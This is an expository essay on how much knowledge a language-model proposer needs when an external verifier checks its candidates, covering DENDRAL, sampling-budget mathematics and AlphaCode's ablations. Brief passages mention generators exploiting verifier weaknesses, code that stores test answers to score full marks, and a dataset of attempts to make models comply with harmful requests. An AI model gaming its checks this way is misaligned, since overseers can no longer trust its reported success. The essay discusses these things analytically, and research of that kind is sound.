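# How much a language model must know for generate-and-test to work

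## What is a generate-and-test system, and where can its knowledge sit?

Generate-and-test is a problem-solving method in which one part of a system produces possible answers and another part checks them, until an answer passes or the system stops. Computer scientists were using it in the 1960s, when hand-written programs produced the answers. Today the answers often come from a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They may be computer programs, plans or mathematical constructions. The method suits language models because a checker can catch their mistakes. It also raises the question of how much knowledge the model itself needs if something else does the checking.

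### The loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, or nothing if there is no such value. Someone has written two tests, which require the function to return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4].

The *proposer*, the part of the system that produces candidates, starts with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item. The *verifier*, an external program that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, runs it. The function returns the right answer for the first list. For the second it returns 5, because the two 5s are the last two items in the sorted list. The verifier rejects it. The proposer then produces `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting. Both tests pass and the loop stops.

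If the verifier only rejects a candidate, the next one is more or less a fresh guess. A *critic* is a verifier that also reports what is wrong, here something like "returned 5 for [5, 5, 4], expected 4", so the proposer can revise its candidate. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning framework that joins a language model to a bank of critics. Their feedback ranges from "No, try again" to a list of every error, and some critics also suggest repairs, which is part of the proposer's job.

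The loop may never succeed, so it needs a *sampling budget*, which is the maximum number of candidates the system may generate for one problem.

### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate. The two tests above are not sound, because they accept a function that crashes on the list [7, 7]. Removing the duplicate leaves only one value, and the function should return nothing in that case. Most test suites have this weakness because they try only some inputs. A program that checks the arithmetic in a number puzzle can be sound. So can a plan validator, which checks each action in a plan against a formal description of the domain, if that description is correct.

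With a sound verifier, everything the system accepts is correct, whether the proposer is an expert or a random-number generator. This guarantee covers only accepted candidates. If the proposer keeps offering `sorted(xs)[-2]` under new variable names, a perfect verifier will reject it every time. A system is *complete* if it will eventually find a correct candidate whenever one exists, and a verifier cannot make a system complete. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise say that soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on the language model's ability to generate the relevant candidates.

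Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) illustrate how wide the gap can be in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, for travel itineraries that met a set of constraints. On its own, it solved 15 of 180 problems. With critics and a budget of ten rounds, it solved 43. For the other 137, the system returned no answer rather than a wrong one.

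Completeness alone is easy to achieve but has little practical value. A program that tried every string of printable characters, shortest first, would be complete for any task that some program can solve. But even the flawed candidate `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is 19 characters long, and there are about 4 × 10³⁷ strings of that length. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²¹ years. To be useful in practice, the system must generate a correct candidate within the budget, which requires something to guide the search.

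### Three places for knowledge

The knowledge that steers the search can sit in the proposer. In the example, the proposer needed to have learned that `set` removes duplicates and what Python code looks like. Knowing what Python code looks like rules out nearly all of those 4 × 10³⁷ strings.

Knowledge can also sit in the verifier, as knowledge of what counts as right, and the amount needed varies. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a checker for a number puzzle takes almost no effort to write, whereas for other problems it takes substantial work to write the checker or the simulator that stands in for it. A language model can do some of this work. Gundawar and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, could write critics that performed as well as the existing ones after small corrections. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests this ability in agents, meaning language models that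 work through a task with tools. The agent reads the task and must write a working verifier, but it can try out its draft only on candidates it has made up itself.

A language model can also judge the candidates, but it is not a sound verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the success of its verdicts depends on the difficulty of the problem, the capability of the model that wrote the solution, and the model doing the judging. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes a worse problem, in which a generator can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic weaknesses and earn high marks for output that is neither correct nor useful. With a bigger budget, the generator may then just find more of those weaknesses.

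The last place knowledge can sit is the *human setup*, which is everything people fix before the search starts: the formulation of the problem, the scoring function, any starting program, and the hints in the prompt. In the example, somebody chose [5, 5, 4] as a test, and that input happens to expose the most natural mistake. That choice is also knowledge, and it is easy to overlook when judging what made the system succeed. The places overlap, since a scoring function that a person wrote belongs to both the setup and the verifier. To find out what each part contributes, researchers run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one part and measures the difference. For instance, they might keep the tests and swap the language model for a weaker one.

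### DENDRAL

Knowledge can move between these places, as it did in DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford group began writing in 1965 to work out the structure of unknown organic molecules. Its main evidence was the mass spectrum, a record of the fragments that an instrument produces by bombarding a sample with electrons. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes three phases. The program first took clues from the spectrum, then listed the structures compatible with those clues, and finally predicted a spectrum for each structure and compared it with the real one.

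Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, report a proof that the part of the system that listed structures generated every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms exactly once. That part contained no theory of mass spectrometry, while the checking program, called the Predictor, contained a great deal. This division of labour looks ideal in theory, and it worked on small molecules.

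Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) that the procedure did not scale because "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive". An amine with twenty carbon atoms, for example, can have 14,715,813 different structures. The researchers first tried running the Predictor earlier, on partly built molecules. This also failed, because the Predictor was too slow to run so often, and its theory was strongest at the ends of a molecule, while the generator built from the centre outwards.

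A planning program full of specialised rules, one set for each chemical family, did work. It restricted the generator before it started. For one twenty-carbon amine, the rules and the mass spectrum together cut the 14.7 million structures to 1,284,792. Data from a second instrument, which showed how many methyl groups the molecule had, cut them to one, so some of the improvement came from better data. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that, on problems of this type, the specialised methods could be up to thirty thousand times faster than the general ones.

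For the amines, Buchs, Delfino and colleagues went further and dropped the final check. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, they put all the theory of mass spectrometry into the planning stage and ran the program on 91 spectra. The right structure was in the output every time, although without the second instrument that output could still be a very long list. The program still did its testing during planning, where it compared 31 possible cores for an amine molecule with the spectrum and discarded those that did not fit. These 31 checks replaced checks on millions of whole molecules, so the result does not show that the verifier was dispensable.

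Looking back on DENDRAL, Lindsay and colleagues advised builders of generate-and-test systems to apply as much knowledge as possible in planning rather than testing, because it cuts the search most there. DENDRAL's knowledge came from chemists, and Buchanan and colleagues called extracting it one of the project's biggest bottlenecks, partly because nobody had yet set the theory down in an organised form. A language model learns from text that people have already written, which removes much of that labour but doesn't ensure that the knowledge is correct.

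### Knowledge without a model

*World knowledge* here means anything a proposer has learned that makes it produce good candidates more often than chance would, whether facts, techniques or habits of form. *World model* is a stricter term, meaning an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of an action or change, including one it has never encountered.

DENDRAL had both, in separate programs. One planning rule was for recognising ketones, compounds in which a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28 sits between two carbon chains. The program looked for two peaks in the spectrum whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. For the ketone 2-butanone, which has mass 72, the peaks are at 43 and 57. The rule works because the molecule tends to break on either side of the carbon-oxygen group, and both of the resulting fragments include the group, so the sum counts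 it twice. The rule doesn't contain this explanation. A program that has only the rule can recognise a ketone, but it cannot work out what spectrum an unfamiliar kind of molecule would produce. The Predictor, a crude world model of a mass spectrometer, could do this within its range by applying general principles of how molecules break.

Feigenbaum and colleagues called the planning rules "cookbook recipes" and the Predictor's theory "first principles", and they observed that the recipes were enough for the amines. But the designers had derived the recipes from the theory, so a model did exist, though not in the part of the system that used the recipes.

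Language models could be in a similar position. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, but only 1 of 600 after they disguised the names of the actions and objects and left the underlying problems unchanged. They concluded that GPT-4 was probably retrieving familiar plans, not planning. That seems a reasonable reading of a model that is now several generations old, but GPT-4 could also have failed in this way if it had a genuine internal model of stacking that depended on the ordinary words.

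### Two answers

Kambhampati and colleagues come closest to the view that a language model need only guess if a verifier checks its output, but they still expect the guesses to be informed. They describe language models as rich but unreliable sources of knowledge. In their framework, the model proposes plans and critics check them, so the framework does not depend on the model being able to plan or verify. If that is right, a model's inability to reason is no great obstacle. However, they expect the loop to work poorly wherever the model has trouble producing plausible candidates.

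The other answer is that a verifier helps only when the guesses are already good. DENDRAL's builders held a general version of this view, which they called the knowledge principle. They thought that a system performs well mainly because of its knowledge of its specific domain, and that with this knowledge even a simple inference method is enough. On this view, a verifier can pick out a good candidate but can't make the generator more likely to produce one.

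Both camps can agree that the verifier guarantees correctness, but they disagree about what happens when the proposer gets worse and the verifier stays the same. If success depends mainly on the verifier, a feasible increase in search or feedback should make up for the worse guesses. If it depends mainly on good guesses, the amount of search needed should become unmanageable, as it did with the amines.

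The answer bears on the argument that language models lack a world model, therefore cannot plan, and therefore cannot become dangerous agents. If a verifier can make up for what the proposer lacks, the conclusion does not follow, because a model with no world model could still produce working plans when connected to a good checker, and the danger would lie in the combination. If the guesses must already be good, a loop that succeeds is evidence that the model knows a lot, and the question becomes whether that knowledge is a world model or a large stock of recipes. Even recipes might be enough for some harmful tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues share the premise that language models cannot plan by themselves, but it does not reassure them. They expect "unpleasant consequences" from agents that act without being able to plan, and they see no obvious harm in their own framework unless the plans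 serve malicious goals.

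## How does the number of samples needed depend on the quality of the proposals?

With the same verifier, a worse proposer needs more samples to find a correct candidate. Simple probability mostly determines how many more, and the increase makes it hard to replace knowledge with search unless the verifier can also judge unfinished work.

### The basic formula

A language model gives each possible candidate for a problem some probability, and together these probabilities are its *proposal distribution*. Each sample is a draw from that distribution. Let p be the combined probability of all the correct candidates. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So the chance that at least one of them is correct is

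1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Averaging this over a set of problems gives the *coverage*, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

If each sample is correct with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to get a correct one. To see why, call this average W. The first sample uses one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts over, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 samples, but a run of 1,000 samples has only a 63% chance of including a correct one. It takes about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95% and 4,600 to raise it to 99%.

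All this assumes that the verifier recognises a correct candidate when it sees one, and that the proposer learns nothing from its failures.

### Samples and bits

Halving p doubles the expected number of samples, so we can measure the proposer's shortfall in bits, as log₂(1/p). A proposer with p = 1/1,024 is ten bits short of certainty. Each doubling of the number of samples makes up for one bit. A million samples make up for about 20 bits, and making up for ten more takes about a thousand times as many samples, or a billion.

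A bit here is a factor of two in the chance that a sample solves a particular problem, and it can come from anywhere, including a hint in the prompt. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that writes programs for programming contests. On one problem about prime numbers, the system produced 9 correct programs in 2,048 samples when the prompt was labelled "brute force", and 29 when it was labelled "number theory". Changing the label added about 1.7 bits, which helped as much as tripling the number of samples.

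The same logarithm limits how much selection can do. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses systems that draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score. It measures how much the selected responses differ from the model's ordinary ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Selection can produce a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million samples the limit is 18.5 bits, however much expertise went into the scoring function.

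*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) found a similar rate for importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. In a fairly general setting, the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions, and substantially fewer are not enough.

### How much does a uniform guesser lack?

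According to AlphaCode's published figures, its programs are built from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, which are short chunks of text, and the median solution in its dataset has 606 characters. At roughly three characters per token, that is about 200 tokens. A proposer that chose every token uniformly at random would be about 13 bits short at each position, or about 2,600 bits short of any particular solution, and drawing a million samples would make up for only about 20 of those bits.

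This overstates the difficulty, because a programming problem has many correct solutions. If there are M of them at that length, the shortfall drops by log₂ M bits. Suppose a program has ten variables and each could have any of 1,000 names. That gives 10³⁰ versions of the program, which reduces the shortfall by about 100 bits. Differences in spacing, line order and algorithm reduce it further. But a million uniform guesses would have a reasonable chance of success only if about 93% of the vocabulary were acceptable at each of the 200 positions. Code allows far fewer choices than that, since changing a single character can completely change what a program does.

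Short solutions are easier to find by sampling because there are fewer tokens to get right. AlphaCode solved the prime-number problem with a program of five short lines, perhaps 30 tokens long. Even so, a guesser that picked each token uniformly at random would be as unlikely to write that program on a given try as to call almost 400 coin flips correctly in a row.

With up to a million samples per problem, the trained AlphaCode solved about a third of its validation problems. On most of the problems it solved, it probably lacked around 20 bits or less of the information needed to specify a correct program. Training had supplied the rest, much of which must have been fairly mundane, such as matching brackets and reading the input before using it. The bit count measures how far the proposer has narrowed the search, regardless of whether that came from grammar or from understanding the algorithm.

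### Problems of unequal difficulty

On a single problem where each sample has probability p of being correct, the chance of success rises quite suddenly around 1/p samples. It is about 10% with 0.1/p samples and above 99.99% with 10/p. But when researchers plot coverage over a whole benchmark, it usually climbs slowly.

Coverage climbs slowly because the problems vary widely in p. Take ten problems whose values of p are 1/10, 1/100 and so on down to 1 in 10 billion. A budget of 1,000 samples solves 2.7 of them on average, a budget of 10,000 solves 3.7, and a budget of 100,000 solves 4.7. Each tenfold increase solves one more problem, so coverage grows with the logarithm of the budget, roughly the pattern Li and colleagues saw with AlphaCode.

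Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of samples per problem. When most problems are already solved, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the power law appears if the density of problems with success probability p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero and, under mild conditions, only then. The benchmark must therefore contain enough very hard problems, in the right proportions.

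If a benchmark's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1). In this case b is 1, and halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many samples. When b is 0.3, more problems have p near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

They checked this on two existing datasets, one of the Pythia family of small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and one of attempts to get well-known models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the negative log success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For one model in the second dataset, Llama 3 8B, the aggregate had not followed the power law either. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall of the average.

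So the shape of a coverage curve depends on both the model and the problems in the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers partly create the power laws by choosing problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue a pattern once it looks interesting.

A proposer's *average* shortfall in bits can therefore also be a poor guide to the budget it needs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about KL divergence, which is such an average. If a model's divergence from a reference source of good answers is D, a budget of around exp(D/ε) samples guarantees a failure rate of about ε. But D tends to add up token by token, so the budget this guarantee requires grows exponentially with answer length. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, D grew in proportion to length, yet sampling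 still succeeded across a range of lengths.

For example, suppose a coin lands on its edge once in a thousand throws, and a model trained without an example of this gives it probability zero. That zero makes the divergence infinite, even though the model can reproduce the other 999 outcomes in every thousand. For a budget of N samples, Chen and colleagues instead measure how often the model makes a reference answer at least N times less likely than the reference source does. They prove that sampling about N times and keeping the best answer works if and only if such cases are rare.

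For some problems p, the chance that a single sample is correct, may be zero, and then no number of samples helps. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls these problems blind spots. On a benchmark of 500 software repairs, coverage for a small OpenAI model was 79.0% with eight samples and 79.2% with sixteen. The paper does not treat this plateau as a direct measurement of blind spots, because a problem with p = 1/10,000 would almost certainly go unsolved in sixteen samples too, and most users would not draw enough samples to tell the difference.

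### Checking one step at a time

So far the verifier has judged only finished candidates. Things change a great deal if it can judge parts of them.

A lock with 20 dials, each with 100 positions, has 10⁴⁰ combinations, so someone who guesses all 20 dials at once needs about 10⁴⁰ tries. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, the guesser can set one dial at a time, with about 100 guesses for each, and open the lock after about 2,000 guesses. The guesser lacks about 133 bits of information in both cases, but the clicks let it find them about 6.6 bits at a time instead of all at once, so the numbers of guesses needed for each dial add instead of multiplying.

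*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models. The model chooses each symbol of a binary string at random, and only the string of all zeros is correct. On average, the system makes 2ᴰ·D calls to the model if the verifier checks only whole strings of length D, but 2D calls if it checks each symbol as it is generated. For a string of 20 symbols, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

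This is probably the best argument for relying on the verifier, because even a proposer with no knowledge succeeds here with few samples. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which scores the programs it generates and builds on the best ones, works partly because it gets graded feedback of this general kind. But the saving in samples depends on two conditions that real problems often don't meet.

Partial credit has to reward progress towards a full solution. The number of tests passed is an obvious score for unfinished code, but a program that stores the answers to those tests gets full marks, and building on it doesn't lead to a full solution.

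The other condition is that a step worth keeping must not lead to a dead end. The lock has no dead ends, because setting one dial never makes another impossible to set. In Botta and colleagues' proofs, the verifier accepts the beginning of an answer only if it can be completed correctly. This can be hard to check. Suppose the problem is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice takes a little addition, but checking a half-finished one means finding out whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is the original problem again on a shorter list. The problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems, so nobody knows how to write a fast verifier for half-finished choices either. The difficulty has moved from the proposer to the verifier. DENDRAL's builders had a similar difficulty when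 they tried to test half-built molecules.

In practice, a system can work with an imperfect step-checker if it can undo its mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained a verifier for a model that writes test cases for Python functions, and let the system erase the last few tokens when the verifier rejected its output so far. This beat the simpler sampling methods on accuracy, efficiency and variety. Without some way to recover, errors accumulate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that the chance of failure over a whole sequence is at most the number of steps times the chance of error at each step. For this bound to guarantee 99% success over 20 steps, the chance of error at each step must be at most 1 in 2,000.

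### Two limiting results

People arguing about how much a searcher has to know often cite two results from the theory of search that seem to support opposite conclusions.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure now called universal search. It runs every possible program at once, giving each program of length ℓ bits a 1/2^ℓ share of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If some program of length ℓ solves the problem in t steps, universal search finds a solution in about 2^ℓ · t steps, plus the time spent checking. Because 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, when answers can be checked, a search that uses no knowledge of the subject can match the best possible method up to a constant factor.

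The constant factor in universal search doubles with each bit of the solver's length, just as the number of samples needed doubles with each missing bit of information. Plain text takes seven bits per character, so for a solver just 100 characters long the factor is about 10²¹⁰. The relevant length is that of a program that *finds* the answer, which can be much shorter than the answer itself. For example, a few lines of code can produce a table of a million primes. Still, universal search gives no reason to expect that a generator with no knowledge, paired with a verifier, will work with any feasible amount of compute.

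David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems in 1997. The theorems show that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems on a finite set of candidates, provided that neither method tests the same candidate twice. For example, if there are three candidates and each may be right or wrong, there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tries first is right in four of them, and whichever it tries next is right in two of the other four. The order of testing makes no difference on average, because the result for one candidate gives no information about the others.

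The theorems imply that no proposer is good at everything, and that one which beats chance on some problems does so because it suits them. They don't rule out a language model being far better than chance at the problems people care about, because they give equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates. Nearly all of those assignments are patternless noise, while the scores in programming contests and chemistry have patterns. The theorems also don't require the useful knowledge to be in the proposer, since a person can fit the search to the problem by choosing a helpful scoring function.

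Universal search avoids the tie because it favours problems that short programs can solve. That preference reflects very little knowledge about the world, which is presumably why the search needs so much computation.

### Enumeration against a language model

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares blind enumeration with a language model for finding a hidden rule. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data.) In the main experiments, each rule labels strings of 100 symbols as yes or no. The model receives 100 labelled strings and writes up to five Python programs. The system runs the programs on another 100 labelled strings, keeps the most accurate one, and measures that program's accuracy on 10,000 new strings. The model gets no feedback on its programs.

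The comparison of the two methods is theoretical, because running the full enumeration would take far too long even for very short programs. A model that gives good programs a combined probability p needs about 1/p proposals to find one, however many bad programs exist. Five proposals make up for only 2.3 bits of missing information, so a model that succeeds with five depends very little on repeated sampling.

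The table gives the chosen program's accuracy on five of the 13 tasks, in percent, where guessing would score 50. Models with "tools" can run code before they answer. The last row is a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by mutation and selection without a language model.

| Proposer | Parity of all positions | Parity of 10 hidden positions | Prime number | Prime after adding 47 | SHA-256 parity |
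|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, no tools | 100 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.8 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 49.0 |

GPT-5-Thinking reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks with tools, but on only one without them. This complicates the comparison, because a model with tools can test many ideas on the labelled strings before it submits a program. The count of five proposals leaves out this testing. Singhal and colleagues credit much of the gain to the loop of writing, running and fixing code.

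Even so, the inner loop can't have been guessing blindly. In the second task, the label depends on whether the number of 1s in ten unknown positions is odd or even, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Anyone who recognises the rule can treat each labelled string as a linear equation and use a standard calculation to narrow the options to a handful, so knowing that technique reduces the search by roughly 40 bits.

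The failure on SHA-256 is surprising because a program for this rule can be very short. SHA-256 is a standard function whose output looks random. Python's standard library includes it, and it surely appeared many times in these models' training data. However, the labelled strings contain no visible trace of the function, so they don't make a model more likely to propose it. Testing on the second hundred strings would have immediately identified a correct program. The model probably had all the knowledge it needed but still gave the correct program almost no probability.

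Singhal and colleagues take the 80.6% on shifted primes as a sign that the model often finds real structure rather than just recalling familiar tests. That may be right, but the drop from 100% after a change as small as adding 47 suggests that familiarity also helped. They expect p to fall as programs get longer or less like what the model has seen, and they suggest drawing more samples as one remedy, but this soon becomes impractical. If each extra line halves p, a program 30 lines longer needs about a billion times as many samples.

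## What did a million samples per problem buy AlphaCode?

AlphaCode is a good system for comparing the value of samples with the value of knowledge because its designers varied both. They sampled up to a million programs for each contest problem, and they also drew large numbers of samples from weaker versions of the model. The extra samples helped, but they were a very inefficient substitute for training.

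### From problem to submission

AlphaCode's problems come from Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests. One problem gives two strings of letters, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. The statement includes a few worked examples but no hint about the method. A contestant's program must pass a much longer set of hidden tests within two seconds. AlphaCode solved this problem by comparing the strings from the end and dropping two letters from s whenever the last letters differ, because pressing backspace in place of a letter skips that letter and deletes the one before it.

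Li and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learned to predict 715 gigabytes of code in 12 programming languages from the code-sharing site GitHub. In *fine-tuning*, it learned from 13,328 past contest problems, with hundreds of human submissions for each. Many of these submissions were wrong, so each was labelled correct or incorrect. For each new problem, the prompt always contained the label for a correct solution.

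For each new problem, the system went through four steps:

1. It sampled up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary them, it put random topic tags and a random difficulty rating in each prompt.
2. It ran the programs on the worked examples and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them.
3. It ran thousands of the survivors on new inputs, which a second model had written, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs.
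4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten submissions.

Starting with the largest groups worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect programs can be wrong in many different ways.

The random tags were about as useful as accurate ones. With 1,024 samples per problem, a version of the model solved 13.5% of problems when each sample had its own random tags and 13.3% when every sample had the true tags. When all the samples for a problem shared one random set, it solved 11.9%. Apparently a wide spread of guesses can make up for not knowing which kind of algorithm a problem needs, at least when there are only a few dozen common kinds.

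AlphaCode's verifier is mostly the worked examples, which many incorrect programs also pass. The largest model wrote at least one program that passed them on 92% of the validation problems, but the full system solved only about a third of the problems within ten submissions. The system still needed the examples. When Li and colleagues skipped the filtering and submitted ten samples at random, the solve rate stayed flat no matter how many samples they drew.

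### What larger budgets bought

The table gives the percentage of the 117 validation problems that different versions of AlphaCode solved with ten submissions. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All versions were fine-tuned, and only the last one used the grouping step.

| Version | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
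| 1B, no pre-training | 4.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 | – |
| 1B, pre-trained on Python code only | 5.8 | 11.1 | 15.5 | – |
| 1B, pre-trained mostly on ordinary text | 9.7 | 16.1 | 21.2 | – |
| 1B, pre-trained on all the GitHub code | 12.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| 9B | 16.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 41B | 16.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 41B, with grouping | 21.0 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Increasing the samples per problem from 1,000 to a million raised the 41B model's solve rate from 16.9% to 31.8%, or from about 20 problems to about 37. On average, each additional problem solved took nearly seven million extra samples. The gains shrank with each tenfold increase, from 7.0 percentage points to 4.3 and then 3.6. These solve rates are somewhat inflated, because the dataset's tests accept some programs that are wrong or too slow.

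Most of the problems AlphaCode solved were easy. On a separate set of test problems, the 41B model with 100,000 samples solved 69.5% of those in the easiest band and 7.8% of those in a band near the top of the difficulty scale. Li and colleagues also simulated entering ten Codeforces contests, where AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. When they lifted the limit of ten submissions, its average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

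Larger models gained more from extra samples. The 9B and 41B models tied at 1,000 samples, but at a million the 41B model was 1.7 points ahead. The difference is clearer with the 1B model. By interpolation between the figures in the table, it needed about 8,000 samples to match the 41B model's score with 1,000, or eight times as many. To reach 24.2%, it needed a million samples, about 85 times as many as the roughly 12,000 the 41B model needed.

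Extra samples mainly solve problems that a model narrowly fails to solve with fewer samples, and the larger models probably had more of those. Their samples took more computing power to produce, but when Li and colleagues gave larger and smaller models equal computing power for sampling, the larger ones overtook the smaller ones once that amount was high enough.

Better models don't always have steeper curves, though. A model that solved everything on its first try would have a flat one. Some improvements to AlphaCode's training raised the curve without making it steeper. For example, a series of refinements to the 1B model added 5.7 points at 1,000 samples and 4.6 points at a million.

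### The value of pre-training

The 1B model solved 12.4% of the problems with 1,000 samples per problem when it was pre-trained on GitHub code, but only 10.5% with 100,000 samples per problem when it wasn't. Pre-training therefore helped more than drawing 100 times as many samples.

The last tenfold increase in samples gave the model without pre-training another 3.5 points. If each further tenfold increase did the same, that model would need about 350,000 samples to reach 12.4% and about 140 million to reach 21.5%, which the pre-trained model reached with 100,000. These estimates may be too low, because AlphaCode's curves bend downwards at high sample budgets.

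Even the model without pre-training had learned from thousands of contest problems and their solutions, so this ablation doesn't compare a model that has relevant knowledge with one that has none. In a separate check, a 1B model that was pre-trained on the GitHub code but not fine-tuned solved none of the validation problems with 13,000 samples per problem. Presumably the model learned to write working code from GitHub, and learned from the contest problems how to turn a problem statement into a suitable program.

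It is harder to say which part of the pre-training mattered. At 100,000 samples, the version trained mostly on ordinary text did almost as well as the one trained on all the GitHub code, and much better than the one trained only on Python code. At 1,000 samples, it was 2.7 points behind the version trained on all the code. Practice with English may help a model follow a long problem statement, but the comparison can't isolate that effect, because the text collection also contained some GitHub code and the Python version could submit only Python programs.

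### Does the model use the problem statement?

With a million samples, a system might be able to solve a problem using little of its description. It could match the word "prime", say, and generate every common program about prime numbers until one passed the examples. Li and colleagues tested for this by changing the wording of problems.

In one test, the 1B model wrote 50,000 programs for each of six wordings of a single easy problem, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list.

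| Wording | Correct samples (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.1 |
| The same problem inside a story about a birthday present | 19.4 |
| The same problem in words instead of symbols | 19.7 |
| Largest product of *any* two numbers | 3.2 |
| *Smallest* product of two neighbours | 0.1 |
| Largest value of an unspecified function | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues appear to have counted programs that solve the *original* problem, since no program could be correct for an unspecified function. If so, the low figures are not failures, and the 0.1% is a good result, because the model almost never wrote a program for the largest product when asked for the smallest. The model was clearly not producing the same mixture of programs for every problem about products in a list.

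The test used only one problem and a small model. The reworded statements also had different outputs in their worked examples, so the model could have detected the change from those numbers as well as from the words.

Broader tests on the validation problems gave more mixed results. With 1,024 samples, the 1B model normally solved 13.5% of them. It still solved 10.1% when the researchers made the statements incoherent by giving up to six variables a random new name each time they appeared, and 6.7% when they deleted each word with a probability of 40%. Li and colleagues infer from the renaming test that other parts of a description provide important cues. That seems right, and a person could also guess what some of these problems were from the examples and the remaining words. But it means the model could solve many problems from the gist, without following the statement precisely. Inconsistent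 names hurt the larger models relatively more and barely affected the smallest one, so larger models probably keep better track of what each variable stands for.

The most informative changes made problems easier. In one problem, a girl called Mocha can repeatedly combine the numbers in a list using bitwise AND, which keeps a binary 1 only where both numbers have one. She wants to make the largest number in the list as small as possible. Solving the problem requires noticing that the best result comes from combining all the numbers. When Li and colleagues replaced the story with an instruction to compute the AND of the whole list, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 55%. On another of the five problems they simplified this way, it rose from 0.95% to 85.4%, a gain of about 6.5 bits.

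In those two cases, the model could write the program fairly easily once it had the idea, but it usually lacked the idea until a person supplied it by rewriting the problem statement. Without such help, the model uses much of its sampling on a problem like Mocha's to find the right approach by chance.

None of these tests shows how the model got from a problem statement to an algorithm. It may have reasoned about what the problem required or matched features of the statement to techniques that had worked on similar problems. Either would make its programs change with the statement's wording.

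### Checks for copying

To guard against AlphaCode succeeding by memorising answers, Li and colleagues used only validation problems that appeared after all the training data. They then tried one solution from each training problem on the validation problems, and none solved any of them. When they instead split old and new problems at random, these solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems, so a carelessly built test can leak answers.

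The researchers also looked for long stretches of text that AlphaCode's correct programs shared with the training data. The overlaps were about as common as in human solutions and mostly involved routine code for reading the input. The researchers examined 50 of the programs more closely and found no copying of the central logic.

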